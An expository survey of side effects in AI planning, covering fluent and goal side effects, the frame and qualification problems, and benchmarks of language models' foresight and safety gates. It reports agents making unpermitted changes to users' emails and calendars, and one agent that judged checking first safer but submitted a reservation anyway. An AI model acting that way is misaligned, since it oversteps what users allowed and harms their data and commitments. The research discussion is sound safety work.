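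### Changed fluents and blocked goals

Planning research has definitions precise enough for a program to apply. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, start with STRIPS, where a goal is a set of facts to make true. A plan has a "fluent side effect" on f if either

- f is false at the start and true at the end, and f isn't in the goal; or
- f is true at the start and false at the end.

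The vocabulary is the planner's list of fluents, the baseline is the starting state, and the horizon is the end of the plan. The starting state is a suitable baseline here because classical planning assumes that nobody else acts and nothing happens by itself. Doing nothing would therefore leave everything as it was, so comparing against the starting state gives the same result as comparing against inaction.

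Under this definition, even the cup's leaving the cupboard counts as a side effect when the goal is for the cup to be on the table, because a STRIPS goal can't include a fact becoming false. Counting it doesn't affect the choice of plan if every plan has to move the cup, but it would clutter a list of side effects meant for a person to read.

A planner can look for the plan with the fewest fluent side effects, but that count depends on how someone divided the world into fluents. Counting also treats a broken vase the same as a lamp left on. Klassen and colleagues therefore also define side effects by how a plan affects other agents. A plan has a "goal side effect" on another agent if that agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards.

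Their main example is a robot truck on its way to a factory. It leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter an oily square. A beaver might want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon might want to reach a fountain. The truck can clean up to three squares. Klassen and colleagues compared the plans that different methods found:

| Method | Fluent side effects | Animal goals blocked (of 3) |
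|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 17 | 3 |
| Fewest changed fluents | 13 | 3 |
| Fewest blocked goals | not reported | 1 |

Changing fewer fluents didn't help the animals, because it matters which squares the truck cleans. The better plan took 38 seconds to find instead of half a second.

They also define a "policy side effect", which occurs when another agent's existing plan for reaching its goal stops working. In one of their examples, the raccoon can still reach the fountain, but the truck has made its planned route unusable.

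The idea of goal side effects partly solves the puzzle about fridgeons. Nobody has a goal that involves fridgeons, so it doesn't matter how many a plan creates. But the modeller has to list the agents, what each can do and what each might want. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the goals on its list could disrupt other goals that nobody thought to include.

Their method checks each goal separately, right after the plan ends. Suppose a robot leaves only enough flour for one cake. Either of two roommates can still bake a cake, so by this method the robot has blocked neither goal, although they can't both bake one. The method also assumes that nobody else acts while the robot carries out its plan.

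Krakovna and colleagues' measure, relative reachability, also concerns what remains possible, but for the agent itself. For each state in the model, it calculates how much harder the state is for the agent to reach than it would be from the baseline, counting states that are easier to reach as zero, and then averages the results. This measure can miss effects on others. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf, where the robot can still reach it but shorter agents can't. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem in reinforcement learning by making the agent's reward depend on how well others can expect to do afterwards.

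Recent work has kept both approaches. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends a method that penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The new version accepts any scoring function and adjusts the strength of the penalty as it runs. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) adds a single fluent to a classical planning model to count the dangers a plan has triggered. The result is easy to read, but someone has to write each danger into the model first.

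### Side effects on beliefs

The side effects described so far are all physical. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) also count changes in what agents know or believe as side effects, if those changes aren't part of the objective. A robot can create a false belief by moving something when nobody is looking, or leave someone ignorant by changing their password. Even a true belief can be a bad side effect, as when someone finds out about their own surprise party.

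They tested this in a simulated kitchen, where a robot cooks a meal using utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another. Afterwards, a person who hasn't seen any of this comes in to get something. A robot that considers only its own task puts everything in the nearer cupboard. The person then looks for the dishes in their usual place, doesn't find them, and needs seven extra steps. In another version, the person checks only one cupboard and never finishes their task. A robot that also considers what the person is likely to expect puts everything back where it was, which takes the robot four extra steps.

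The robot could do this because the researchers wrote out by hand what the person might do. The method has no explicit model of beliefs. It detects a false belief only if the belief leads the person to do worse, so it doesn't count a harmless false belief as a side effect.

Adding beliefs also makes the vocabulary problem worse. If a robot breaks a vase in front of ten people, all ten now know it is broken. Klassen and colleagues call such effects trivial, but a complete list of side effects would include them.

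### What did the user allow?

For agents that work in software, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) replaces the baseline with a list of permissions. Let W be the set of changes an agent makes to emails, calendars and support tickets during a task, and A the set it has permission to make, including routine bookkeeping. The side effects, which the paper calls collateral damage, are

**W \ A,**

meaning everything in W that isn't in A. This covers every change along the way, so if an agent cancels a meeting and then restores it, the cancellation still counts. But it covers only the agent's own changes. If an agent forwards the wrong email and the recipient cancels a contract because of it, the forwarding is on the list and the cancelled contract isn't.

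The researchers ran 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 tasks each. They found collateral damage in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers treated ambiguous requests, such as "forward Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails have that subject. They decided that the agent may not change anything until it asks which email the user means, so any change before then counts as collateral damage. Without the ambiguous tasks, the figure for successful runs falls from 12.8% to 4.1%. They present their boundary between permitted changes and collateral damage as a default that others can inspect, not as the only correct one.

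Abrich compares each run with a correct one instead. In one task, an agent has to request money from three coworkers who haven't paid for their share of a dinner. Abrich took a correct run and repeated its last request, so that one coworker received two. The benchmark's tests passed this run because they checked that every new request matched an expected share but didn't count the requests. Comparing the run's records with those of the correct run reveals the extra request. A starting-state baseline would show only that there are four new requests, and we would still need to know that there should be three.

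This baseline requires someone to work out a correct run first, and an agent that finds a different but equally good way to do the task may seem to have caused side effects. Abrich wrote the faulty runs by hand to look for gaps in the tests, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes. He also repaired the tests by adding a count and tried them on earlier runs by real agents. In one, an agent that had to add songs to a queue also started playing music. The repaired tests passed that run too, because they checked how many songs were in the queue but not whether the player was on.

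## What can a model of the world leave out?

Abrich's repaired tests did not detect the music because nobody had written a check for the player. A model of actions can have similar gaps, and some of them lead to valid proofs of false conclusions.

Reiter's successor state axioms depend on the causal completeness assumption, that the model lists every way in which each fluent can change. Suppose the list of what breaks a vase contains only drops and explosions. A robot slams a door, and the vibration shakes a vase off its shelf, breaking it. The axiom implies that the vase is still intact, because it was intact before and slamming a door isn't on the list. The deduction is valid, but the axiom is false because the list is incomplete.

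More generally, suppose action a makes fluent F false under condition δ(a, s), but the modeller left δ(a, s) out of γ⁻(a, s). Whenever F and δ(a, s) hold and γ⁻(a, s) does not, the axiom wrongly implies that F still holds afterwards. Nothing marks this conclusion as less certain than the others, because "the wall is still white" and "the vase is still intact" follow from the same kind of formula.

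The error also spreads, because each step of a projection starts from the results of the one before. If the robot next pours water into the vase, the projected result is that the vase holds water and the floor is dry.

If a camera then reports that the vase is broken, the theory contains a contradiction, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A designer can treat a contradiction as a sign that the list of causes is incomplete, but this only catches observed changes.

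A contributor to the *Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change* (1997) suggested separating assumptions about the world from assumptions about what we know of it, and put the assumption that all actions and events are explicitly known in the second group. Causal completeness belongs at least partly in that group too, because the vase broke in an ordinary way that the modeller hadn't listed.

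Miller and Morgenstern's *Problem Page*, an online collection of challenges in commonsense reasoning, includes a problem by Ernest Davis in which Alice and Bob plan a surprise present for their sister, whose birthday is in two weeks. A good theory should imply that the plan fails if one of them tells her. But many other things will happen in those two weeks, so it counts as a weakness if a theory supports the inference that nothing else happens.

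Another problem on the page, by Hayes, changes the Yale shooting story. Instead of waiting, someone might leave the gun in a safe for two years or put it in a ten-ton stamping mill. Other versions replace the gun with a red-hot branding iron or a cup of volatile poison. After two years in a safe, a gun may still be loaded, but a branding iron will be cold. In a model whose only rule for cooling is that dipping the iron in water cools it, the iron will still be red-hot when it comes out of the safe.

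### Unplugging a lead

A false list of causes is only one of the ways a model can be incomplete. Suppose a robot unplugs an extension lead from the wall to make room for a vacuum cleaner. A model of the flat might lack any of the following:

| What is missing | Example | What follows from the model |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The freezer gets its power from the lead, but nobody recorded this | Closed model: the freezer keeps running. Open model: it may or may not |
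| An object | The lead also powers a fish tank heater behind the sofa, which isn't in the model | Closed model: no heater exists. Open model: anything else on the lead loses power, but the heater can't be listed by name |
| A causal rule | The model has fluents for the freezer's power and its temperature, but no rule connecting them | The freezer loses power and stays at −18 °C |
| A fluent | The model has no fluent for temperature | Nothing about temperature, true or false |

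The missing fact is the easiest to deal with, because the robot can already express the question of what the freezer is plugged into and only has to look for the answer. Finding the heater takes a more general search, such as following the lead and checking each socket.

A missing rule is more dangerous than an unknown fact because the model still gives an answer. An open model marks the freezer's power supply as unknown, which might prompt someone to check it. But the successor state axiom for the freezer's temperature is still treated as a complete list of what can change it. If that axiom doesn't mention power, the temperature provably stays the same even if the power is off.

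A missing fluent can make the world look random. Suppose the suitcase with two latches also has a combination lock that isn't in the model. On Monday someone lifts the second latch and the suitcase opens. On Tuesday they do the same thing in what looks like the same state, and the suitcase stays shut. No deterministic rule in the model's vocabulary fits both days, which suggests that something is missing. A modeller might instead write that the suitcase opens half the time, which would fit the data but make the lock harder to discover.

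### The rowboat

The qualification problem concerns the conditions for an action that a model leaves out. McCarthy (1977), in *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence*, introduced it with the simple rule that if things get into a boat at one point on the shore, someone propels the boat to another point, and the things get out, then they are at the second point.

The rule is false for a rowboat that leaks or has no oars. We could require the boat to have oars and not leak, but McCarthy points out in *Circumscription* (1980) that the oars and rowlocks must also be unbroken and fit each other. Someone can always think of another condition. In the 1977 paper, a critic wants the rule to exclude the case where a passing hawk drops a cow turd onto a diesel boat's exhaust stack.

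A long list would also be hard to use because a robot would have to check every entry first, as it would with a long list of exceptions to inertia.

McCarthy's proposal was to replace the list with a single exception: one can cross in a boat unless something prevents it. He writes the same kind of rule for moving blocks:

If nothing prevents moving x onto y in s, then x is on y in result(move x onto y, s).

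Separate axioms list things that prevent a block x from being moved, for example that x is too heavy or that another block covers it. Someone who thinks of a new obstacle can add an axiom without changing the main rule. Circumscription, which assumes that a predicate is true of as few things as possible, then allows the conclusion that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts. For example, if what a robot knows doesn't imply a leak, the robot concludes that there isn't one.

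This requires treating obstacles as things the logic can refer to. McCarthy thought this was an acceptable drawback, since people say things like "besides leakiness, there is something else wrong with the boat", and he challenged anyone who disliked such entities to express that sentence without them.

The rule is now short and usable, but it can still give a wrong answer. McCarthy says the conclusion is correct only if we have taken all the relevant facts into account. For example, a robot that has no information about rowlocks will conclude that a boat without them can be used.

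He also suggested that the frame problem might be a special case of the qualification problem. Inertia has the same form as the boat rule, since a fluent keeps its value unless something changes it. He noted that nobody had fully carried out the reduction. The Yale shooting problem later showed that minimising exceptions is harder than it looked.

### The unmentioned bridge

McCarthy's other main example is a well-known puzzle, which he discusses in the *Missionaries and Cannibals* section of the 1980 paper. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two. If the cannibals ever outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they will eat the missionaries. How can everyone get across?

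In 1968, Saul Amarel represented each state by three digits, which give the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000. One solution takes eleven crossings:

331, 220, 321, 300, 311, 110, 221, 020, 031, 010, 021, 000.

McCarthy was interested in what justifies using the three digits at all. He imagines giving the puzzle to someone who suggests walking half a mile upstream and crossing by a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't rule one out. If we exclude bridges, the solver suggests a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When we tell the solver the intended solution, he objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

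His objections are logically sound, because a bridge is consistent with everything in the puzzle. Amarel's representation therefore doesn't follow from the text in classical logic, even if we add general knowledge about boats and rivers.

Circumscription lets us conclude that there is no bridge, because nothing in the puzzle or in common knowledge implies that there is one. But nothing implies that the boat has oars either, and if we concluded that it has none, no one could cross. McCarthy avoids this by minimising the things that prevent the boat from being used. A lack of oars would be one of these, and since the facts don't imply any such obstacle, we can conclude that the boat is usable.

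We can add the sentence "there is a bridge a mile upstream, and the boat has a leak" without contradicting anything in the puzzle, but then we can no longer justify representing its state with Amarel's three digits.

Everyone accepts the convention that nothing exists in a puzzle unless the text or common knowledge requires it. McCarthy says this convention doesn't carry over to a real river, where circumscription is only "a rule of conjecture". A program might carry out its plan at once or first look for facts that would change the plan.

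One could object that it would be better to assign the bridge a low probability. McCarthy replies that people think of the normal case first and usually don't consider the bridge at all, so they have no occasion to give it a number. This reply is good for obstacles that nobody has thought of but weaker for familiar ones such as leaks, because a company that rents out rowboats can estimate the probability of a leak by counting how many of its boats have one.

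### Where does the water go?

An unlisted condition can do more than stop an action from working. It can also redirect an indirect effect.

Suppose a model of the bath includes an overflow pipe. If the tap is running and the water reaches the overflow hole, the surplus goes through the pipe to the drain, so the floor stays dry. If the pipe has come loose inside the wall, the floor still stays dry, but the surplus runs into the wall.

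We could weaken the rule so that the surplus reaches the drain unless something prevents it. If we then learn that something does, we can no longer conclude that the water reaches the drain. But the model has no rule for where the water goes instead, so by inertia we still wrongly conclude that the inside of the wall is dry. To get the right answer, the modeller needs a fluent for the inside of the wall and a rule for this particular failure.

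When a rowboat leaks, the plan visibly fails, but the bath plan seems to succeed because the bath fills and the floor is dry. People may not notice the damage until months later.

Long causal chains make this worse because every rule in them has its own unlisted conditions. If each of ten links independently works as described 99% of the time, the whole chain works as described about 90% of the time.

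### How much work is an egg?

In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers tried to formalise cracking an egg to test how much knowledge an ordinary action requires. In Davis's problem, a cook cracks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, pulls the halves of the shell apart and lets the contents fall into the bowl. The yolk stays whole, and the cook is left holding the shells.

Davis also asks what happens if the cook:

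- brings the egg down very fast or very slowly,
- puts the egg in the bowl and presses on it steadily,
- uses a bowl made of paper or soft clay, or one smaller than the egg,
- turns the bowl upside down, or
- tries the procedure on a hard-boiled egg, a coconut or an M&M.

Three researchers published solutions in logics of action. Lifschitz presented one in 1998, and Leora Morgenstern published a longer one in 2001. In her abstract, she calls her theory "mid-sized", meaning larger than toy problems such as Yale shooting or the suitcase, but much smaller than the collections of axioms in projects such as CYC. Shanahan's 2004 paper, *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, uses the event calculus. He remarks that most logic-based research produced new logics and studied their properties, with little effort to show how to use them to formalise common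 sense.

The lengths of the articles roughly indicate the work involved. Morgenstern's is 52 journal pages long and Shanahan's is 25, though both include discussion of methods. By comparison, the Yale shooting problem needed four axioms.

Even so, these theories left out or simplified a lot. Johnston and Williams (2007) report in *A Generic Framework for Approximate Simulation in Commonsense Reasoning Systems* that Morgenstern reflected on the difficulty of describing in logic how a liquid flows from an egg into a bowl, or how an object falls. They also call all three solutions brittle when the problem changes. They were promoting a rival method and ran no formal comparison, so their judgment is weak evidence about these particular theories. But Davis also thought very few of the problems on the page could be solved without considerable simplification, and the egg wasn't among the two he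 considered solvable.

Johnston and Williams instead used a simple physical simulation. It represents an eggshell as 60 small masses joined by 90 links, and a link breaks if it stretches too far. Cracks result from broken links, so no rule defines them. To simulate a coconut, one changes the stiffness and breaking point of the material. If the bowl is too small, the egg runs over the side, although nothing in the program defines a full bowl. A few physical laws therefore cover many of Davis's variants.

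The simulation still relies on someone having listed the right laws. At one point an egg slid across the floor "forever", and Johnston and Williams realised that they had left out friction. They noticed because they were watching and knew how eggs behave. Cooking and rotting would also need their own rules. Until someone adds them, a simulated egg stays raw on a hot stove and fresh after six months in a cupboard, because the program applies persistence first and its laws change nothing about the egg in either case.

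### Accepting corrections

Nobody can include everything in a model from the start, so it matters how easily the model can be changed. McCarthy called a representation "elaboration tolerant" if people can add new facts or circumstances without starting over. Miller and Morgenstern use elaboration tolerance as a test on their problem page, where a solution should handle a wide range of variants and contain a core that can be reused for other problems.

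Adding a formula is the simplest change to a model, and changing a number is also fairly easy. Adding an argument to a predicate is much harder. If a model for one robot uses holding(x, s), adding a second robot requires holding(r, x, s), and someone has to rewrite every formula that contains the old predicate.

Amarel's three digits are efficient but not very tolerant of changes to the puzzle, even ones that take one short sentence to state in English. If the boat seats three people, we only have to change which crossings are allowed. But if only one of the cannibals can row, the digits are no longer enough, because they show how many cannibals are on each bank but not which ones.

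McCarthy listed 19 such elaborations of the puzzle, and other researchers adopted them as a test. *Elaboration Tolerance Through Object-Orientation* (2004) applies an idea from programming to them, organising the domain around kinds of objects, such as boats and people, instead of one flat list of formulas. This is meant to let a modeller change one kind of boat without changing the rest of the model.

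Nonmonotonic rules help too. If a model has the rule that a boat works unless something prevents it, and already has an axiom about leaks, adding "the boat has a leak" is enough to withdraw the conclusion that everyone gets across. But elaboration tolerance only makes an omission easier to correct once someone has found it. Even if the fish tank heater could be added to a perfectly tolerant model of the flat in one line, the model would leave it out until someone added that line.

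### Closing part of the world

A robot often knows everything about one small part of the world and very little about the rest. In 1997, Oren Etzioni, Keith Golden and Daniel Weld developed a way to represent this for planning programs, which they called local closed-world information. For a condition φ(x), it means:

For every x, the agent knows that φ(x) is true or knows that φ(x) is false.

For example, a software agent that has listed every file in a folder can conclude that no other file is in it, without assuming anything about files elsewhere. Similarly, a robot that has checked all four sockets on the extension lead can conclude that only the freezer and the heater will lose power. This is safer than assuming that the database lists every appliance in the flat.

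The agent also has to know when the information expires. If another program can write to the folder, the list may be out of date a second later. If the agent moves a file of unknown size into the folder, it still knows which files are there but no longer knows all their sizes.

Local closure deals with missing facts and objects in places the agent can inspect. It can't supply a missing causal rule. Without that rule, the robot may know exactly what is plugged into the lead and still conclude that the freezer stays cold. Local closure also doesn't help with a missing fluent, because the agent can only declare complete knowledge about conditions it can express.

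### Planning to discover something

In 2010, Joseph Halpern, Nan Rong and Ashutosh Saxena extended Markov decision processes, a standard model of decisions with states, actions, probabilities and rewards, to decision makers who don't know all the actions available to them. The decision maker has an extra action, "explore", which sometimes reveals an action it was unaware of.

Whether exploring is enough depends on how the chance of a discovery changes over time. Suppose one useful action is still unknown, and let D(t) be the chance that attempt t reveals it if all earlier attempts have failed. The chance that n attempts all fail is

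**(1 − D(1)) × (1 − D(2)) × … × (1 − D(n)).**

If D(t) = 1/(t + 1), this product is 1/(n + 1). It takes 99 attempts to reduce the chance of failure to 1%, but an agent that keeps exploring will eventually find the action. If D(t) = 1/(t + 1)², the product is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which approaches one half as n grows, so the agent has a 50% chance of never finding the action. An agent is sure to find the action eventually only if the values of D(t) add up to infinity. Halpern and colleagues show that the same condition determines whether an agent can learn to act almost as well as possible.

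The result is useful because it lets an agent plan for what it doesn't know without having to list it. But someone has to supply D(t), which is itself a claim about the unknown. The framework also deals with missing actions, not the missing effects that make a list of side effects go wrong. Experimenting will reveal a new effect only if that effect changes something the agent can observe, and experiments in a real kitchen also have side effects.

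### Two bathrooms

There is a simple argument that no method of listing side effects can catch certain omissions. Imagine two bathrooms with the same fittings, plumbing drawings and repair records. In the first, the overflow pipe is sound. In the second, it has come loose inside the wall, and the model has no fluent for this. A robot plans to run a bath and let some of the water drain through the overflow. The plan wets the inside of the wall only in the second bathroom.

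Let M be everything the model represents, E all the evidence gathered so far, and p the plan. Then:

1. A procedure that uses only M, E and p receives the same inputs in both bathrooms.
2. So it produces the same list of side effects in both.
3. The correct lists are different, because only one contains the wet wall.
4. So the procedure's list is wrong in at least one of the bathrooms.

Guessing doesn't help. If the procedure includes the wet wall with probability q, it is wrong with probability q in the first bathroom and 1 − q in the second, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

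The argument applies to a theorem prover, a simulation or a neural network, provided that E includes everything that shaped the procedure, such as its training data. More computing power doesn't help, because the procedure has no access to anything that differs between the two cases.

However, the argument only concerns a definite list that is correct in both bathrooms. With an added fluent for whether the pipe is loose, the procedure can answer that the wall gets wet *if* the pipe is loose, which is true in both. This answer requires the fluent, but not information about which bathroom the robot is in. The robot can also choose a plan that has no hidden effect in either bathroom, such as turning off the tap before the water reaches the overflow hole.

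New observations can also separate the two cases. Someone could pour a measured jug of water into the overflow hole and check how much reaches the drain. McCarthy gives an example of relying on later information in which an experienced air traveller rarely asks in advance how to get from one flight to the next, because the airport will have signs. This works well at airports because someone has put up the signs, but a loose pipe has no sign, and in some cases the damage is the first thing that could reveal the problem.

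The argument is consistent with the procedure usually being right. If inspectors have opened the walls of 1,000 similar bathrooms and found loose pipes in 30, there is about a 3% chance that the pipe in this one is loose. A procedure that never listed the wet wall would be right about 97% of the time, but one that reported the 3% risk would be more useful.

We can estimate how likely the next side effect is to be of a kind that nobody has listed. I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. Suppose a robot's owner has recorded 200 side effects and sorted them into kinds, and 12 of the kinds have come up exactly once. The chance that the next recorded side effect will be of a new kind is then roughly 12/200, or 6%. The estimate assumes that the robot's future jobs resemble its past ones. It also counts only side effects that someone noticed, so water inside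 a wall wouldn't be in the record until the plaster stained.

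## Do language models foresee indirect effects?

A language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage, can produce a prediction about a plan without anyone first writing a model of the world. We can describe the extension lead and ask what happens when a robot unplugs it, without writing a fluent for the freezer's temperature or a rule linking that temperature to the power supply. The training text probably contained many accounts of freezers thawing, so the prediction may include the food even if the request mentions only a vacuum cleaner.

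In exchange, we lose two guarantees. Reiter's axioms imply that the wall keeps its colour when the robot unplugs the lead. A language model will usually keep the colour the same too, but nothing prevents it from describing a different one later. A program that applies causal rules stops when no more rules apply, by which point it has found every effect they imply. A language model may stop halfway along a causal chain, because it stops when its text resembles a finished answer.

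"Foreseeing" an effect can also mean several things. A model may answer correctly that the freezer will thaw when asked about the freezer. It may mention the thawing when asked only what will happen. It may also act on that prediction, by leaving the lead plugged in or checking with the owner first. A question about the freezer already identifies what might be affected, which is the hardest part, so a good score on such questions doesn't imply that the model would mention the effect without that hint, let alone act on it.

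### Eight small worlds

*ActionReasoningBench* (Handa, Dolin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on eight worlds from a planning competition, with blocks to stack, crates to lift and trucks to drive. Each question contains the rules of the world, a starting state and a sequence of up to 19 actions. An answer set solver, the kind of program that made Reiter's frame default practical, computed the correct answers.

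For one part of the test, they rewrote the rules so that some fluents change only indirectly. In the blocks world, a block is clear if no block is on top of it, and stable if it is clear and on the table. Lifting one block off another can make the lower block clear and then stable, though the rule for lifting includes neither effect. Some of these dependencies are four levels deep. The prompt includes the definitions, so the model only has to apply them.

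Handa and colleagues gave these questions to two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The latter was an early model designed to reason at length before answering. Some questions were true-or-false, and others required a free-form answer, such as a list of everything true of a block.

| Number of actions | GPT-4o, free answer | o1-preview, free answer | GPT-4o, true or false | o1-preview, true or false |
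|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 25% | 81% | 86% |
| 10 | 0% | 23% | 57% | 79% |
| 19 | 0% | 8% | 57% | 71% |
| All | 0% | 18.4% | 65% | 80% |

GPT-4o's 57% on the true-or-false questions is hardly better than guessing, which would get about half of them right. But its 81% after a single action suggests that it could often recognise indirect effects that it didn't mention in its free answers. Handa and colleagues read those answers and found that it frequently left out the indirect fluents. They suspect that it had memorised the original versions of these well-known worlds, which don't contain the added fluents. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

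o1-preview identified most of the indirect fluents but often omitted some, or made mistakes about which ones were false. Free answers are unforgiving in this respect. If a complete answer has 20 items and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it gets the whole list right only 36% of the time. A score of 18.4% is therefore compatible with knowing most of the effects.

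The samples were also small. The published standard errors imply that o1-preview's 18.4% is seven correct answers out of 38, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 33%. They also imply that the pooled true-or-false scores in the last row are 41 out of 63 for GPT-4o and 39 out of 49 for o1-preview.

The results on the rest of the benchmark, which has thousands of questions and no added indirect effects, bear on the frame problem. Some facts in these worlds can never change, such as which locations are connected. The models' accuracy on these facts fell as the action sequences grew longer, while their accuracy on fluents that actions change directly stayed about the same. In a logical model, facts that no action can change are the easiest to handle. Handa and colleagues suggest that the language models lose track of these facts because the descriptions of the actions never mention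 them again.

Training could raise these scores even at the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on the ordinary questions after Handa and colleagues trained it on similar ones. Both GPT-4o and o1-preview have since had several generations of successors, so the table's 2024 scores are a poor guide to current models.

### One call per action

*ProRAC*, from November 2025, describes a way to get better answers from the same kind of model by making it work through the actions one at a time:

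1. The model extracts the starting state, the list of actions and the question from the text.
2. For each action, the model checks whether the action is possible. A separate call then gives it only the current state, the action, the rules and a few examples, and it writes out the new state of every object.
3. The model compares the question with the final state.

The method often helped a lot. On questions about the effects of actions in one transport world, GPT-4o's score rose from about 46% to 91%, and the score of DeepSeek-V3, an open model, rose from 52% to 100%. But the smaller GPT-4o mini sometimes did worse with the method. GPT-4o's score also fell, from 80% to 53%, on questions about the complete state of a grid world, where the starting state lists every connection between locations.

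The loss on the grid makes sense, because step 2 requires the model to copy out everything that *didn't* change. If it copies a long state without error 99% of the time, it has an 83% chance of making no copying errors over 19 actions. A STRIPS planner avoids this problem by leaving unchanged facts in place. A combined system could ask the model only for the changes and use an ordinary program to keep the rest. That would prevent copying errors in unrelated facts, but it wouldn't help the model find indirect changes.

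The method also requires people to first write out the effects of every action. For lifting a crate, the prompt lists six, including that whatever was under the crate is now clear. The model had to derive this kind of effect itself in Handa and colleagues' harder questions. The researchers tested the method on true-or-false versions of that benchmark, so its gains don't show that it would have improved the scores of 0% and 18.4% on free answers.

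Even with this help, the models missed some indirect effects. In the blocks world, a model took a block off another and put it on the table. It recorded that the moved block was clear, but not that the block underneath was now clear too. In other cases, a model changed the state of an unrelated object for no reason, or invented a precondition that ruled out a possible action. The researchers relate these mistakes to the ramification, frame and qualification problems respectively. They don't report how common each kind was.

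While reading the answers, the researchers also found that some of the benchmark's labels were wrong. In one question with 19 actions, the second action has a hoist put down a crate that it isn't holding, yet the benchmark labels the whole sequence as possible. The actions are in alphabetical order, which suggests that a plan that originally worked was sorted. The researchers corrected the errors they found but couldn't check every question.

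Another test from 2025, *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, concerns relevance more than prediction. The model plays a city guide and receives ten facts, among them a broken-down car, an apartment building close to collapse, mimosas in bloom and delayed trains. It has to say which ones matter for a walk to the library. The user then adds a train trip to a museum, which makes the delays relevant. The 13 model versions tested included commercial ones such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and several of the commercial ones scored consistently well. The task is much easier than Dennett's, in which the robot isn't given a list of ten facts that includes the bomb on its wagon.

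### Forecasts from newer models

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, studied whether newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Gemini-3.7-Flash, can warn an AI agent about the consequences of its actions. They used recordings of agents doing household tasks and office-like digital work, where rules limit what an agent may access or publish. Each model received a recording up to some action and had to predict whether that action, or a particular later one, would break a safety rule. The predictions reached up to six actions ahead in the digital tasks and up to three in the household ones.

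Overall accuracy was misleading, because a forecaster that always answers "safe" is usually right when most actions are safe. Recall, the share of risky actions that the forecaster detects, is more informative. Several models' recall dropped when they had to forecast beyond the immediate action, even where accuracy held up. One model's recall stayed fairly stable.

The task tests both whether a model can follow causal chains and whether it can predict an agent's decisions. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent inspects an internal report, drafts a summary, and then publishes a version that contains people's personal details. To predict the violation at the first step, a forecaster has to guess that the agent will later forget to remove the details. In the earlier sections, projection starts from a known plan. A model could trace the effects of such a plan perfectly and still do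 badly on this task because it can't predict what the agent will decide.

### From forecast to action

Zhao and colleagues then let agents use the forecasts while working. In one setup, the agent could ask for a forecast and was free to ignore it. In the other, a gate checked each proposed action and sent it back for revision if the predicted outcome was bad. In the main comparison, the same model served as agent and forecaster.

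Optional forecasts did little to improve safety. Agents requested a forecast in 25% to 47% of the digital tasks and at most 16% of the household tasks. In the digital tasks, they usually changed their next action after a forecast, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe was between 0% and 20%, depending on the model. Safety adherence, a score out of 100 for keeping to the rules, rose slightly for two models and fell for two.

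The gate had a larger effect. The table gives each result without forecasts and then with the gate:

| Model | Safety adherence, digital tasks | Task completion score, digital tasks | Household tasks completed with confirmed safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
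| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

The gate made all four agents safer in the digital tasks, though two of them completed noticeably less of their work. In the household tasks it clearly helped only Gemini. With the gate, the models also had to process about six times as much text in the digital tasks and three times as much in the household ones.

To test whether agents use the content of forecasts, Zhao and colleagues emptied some, garbled others, and replaced others with irrelevant text, such as a remark about folders in the workspace. With Qwen3.5-27B, irrelevant text raised safety adherence by 3.5 points compared with the real explanation, but lowered task completion by 10.5 points. The researchers conclude that the safety gains don't depend on agents understanding the forecast.

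That conclusion is right about the explanations but overstated for the forecasts as a whole. Four of their five kinds of tampering kept the original verdict of "risky" or "safe", so the gate could still block actions the forecaster considered risky. Without a useful reason for the refusal, an agent can't easily find a better way to do its task, which is consistent with the drop in completion.

In the fifth kind, they reversed the verdicts as well. Safety adherence rose to 90.1, but the completion score fell sharply to 13.7, presumably because the gate was now blocking the many harmless actions. An agent that does almost nothing breaks few rules, so a high safety score alone isn't enough to show good foresight.

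The most interesting variant replaced the forecast with a trial run. The system carried out the proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, checked the result against the safety rules, and reported what had happened. This removes most of the guesswork about the next step, yet Qwen3.5-27B scored 84.7 for safety, about the same as with ordinary forecasts. So predicting the immediate result better wouldn't have helped this agent much. The remaining violations may come from later steps, from effects that the checks don't cover, or from the agent's response to the feedback.

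Sometimes an agent foresees a problem by itself and goes ahead anyway. In one recorded run without a forecaster, an agent arranging a group reservation noted that checking with the provider first would be "an extra round trip but safer". It then authorised and submitted the reservation before the provider had answered its question.

In *CAREFUL-BENCH*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tried telling agents what their tools do. They took 128 functions from simulated services for files, messages, travel and so on, ran each one, and compared the state before and after to see what it changed. Human and AI annotators then judged which changes were destructive, such as deleting data or moving money. Kovalenko and Redchych added this information to the descriptions that the agents read.

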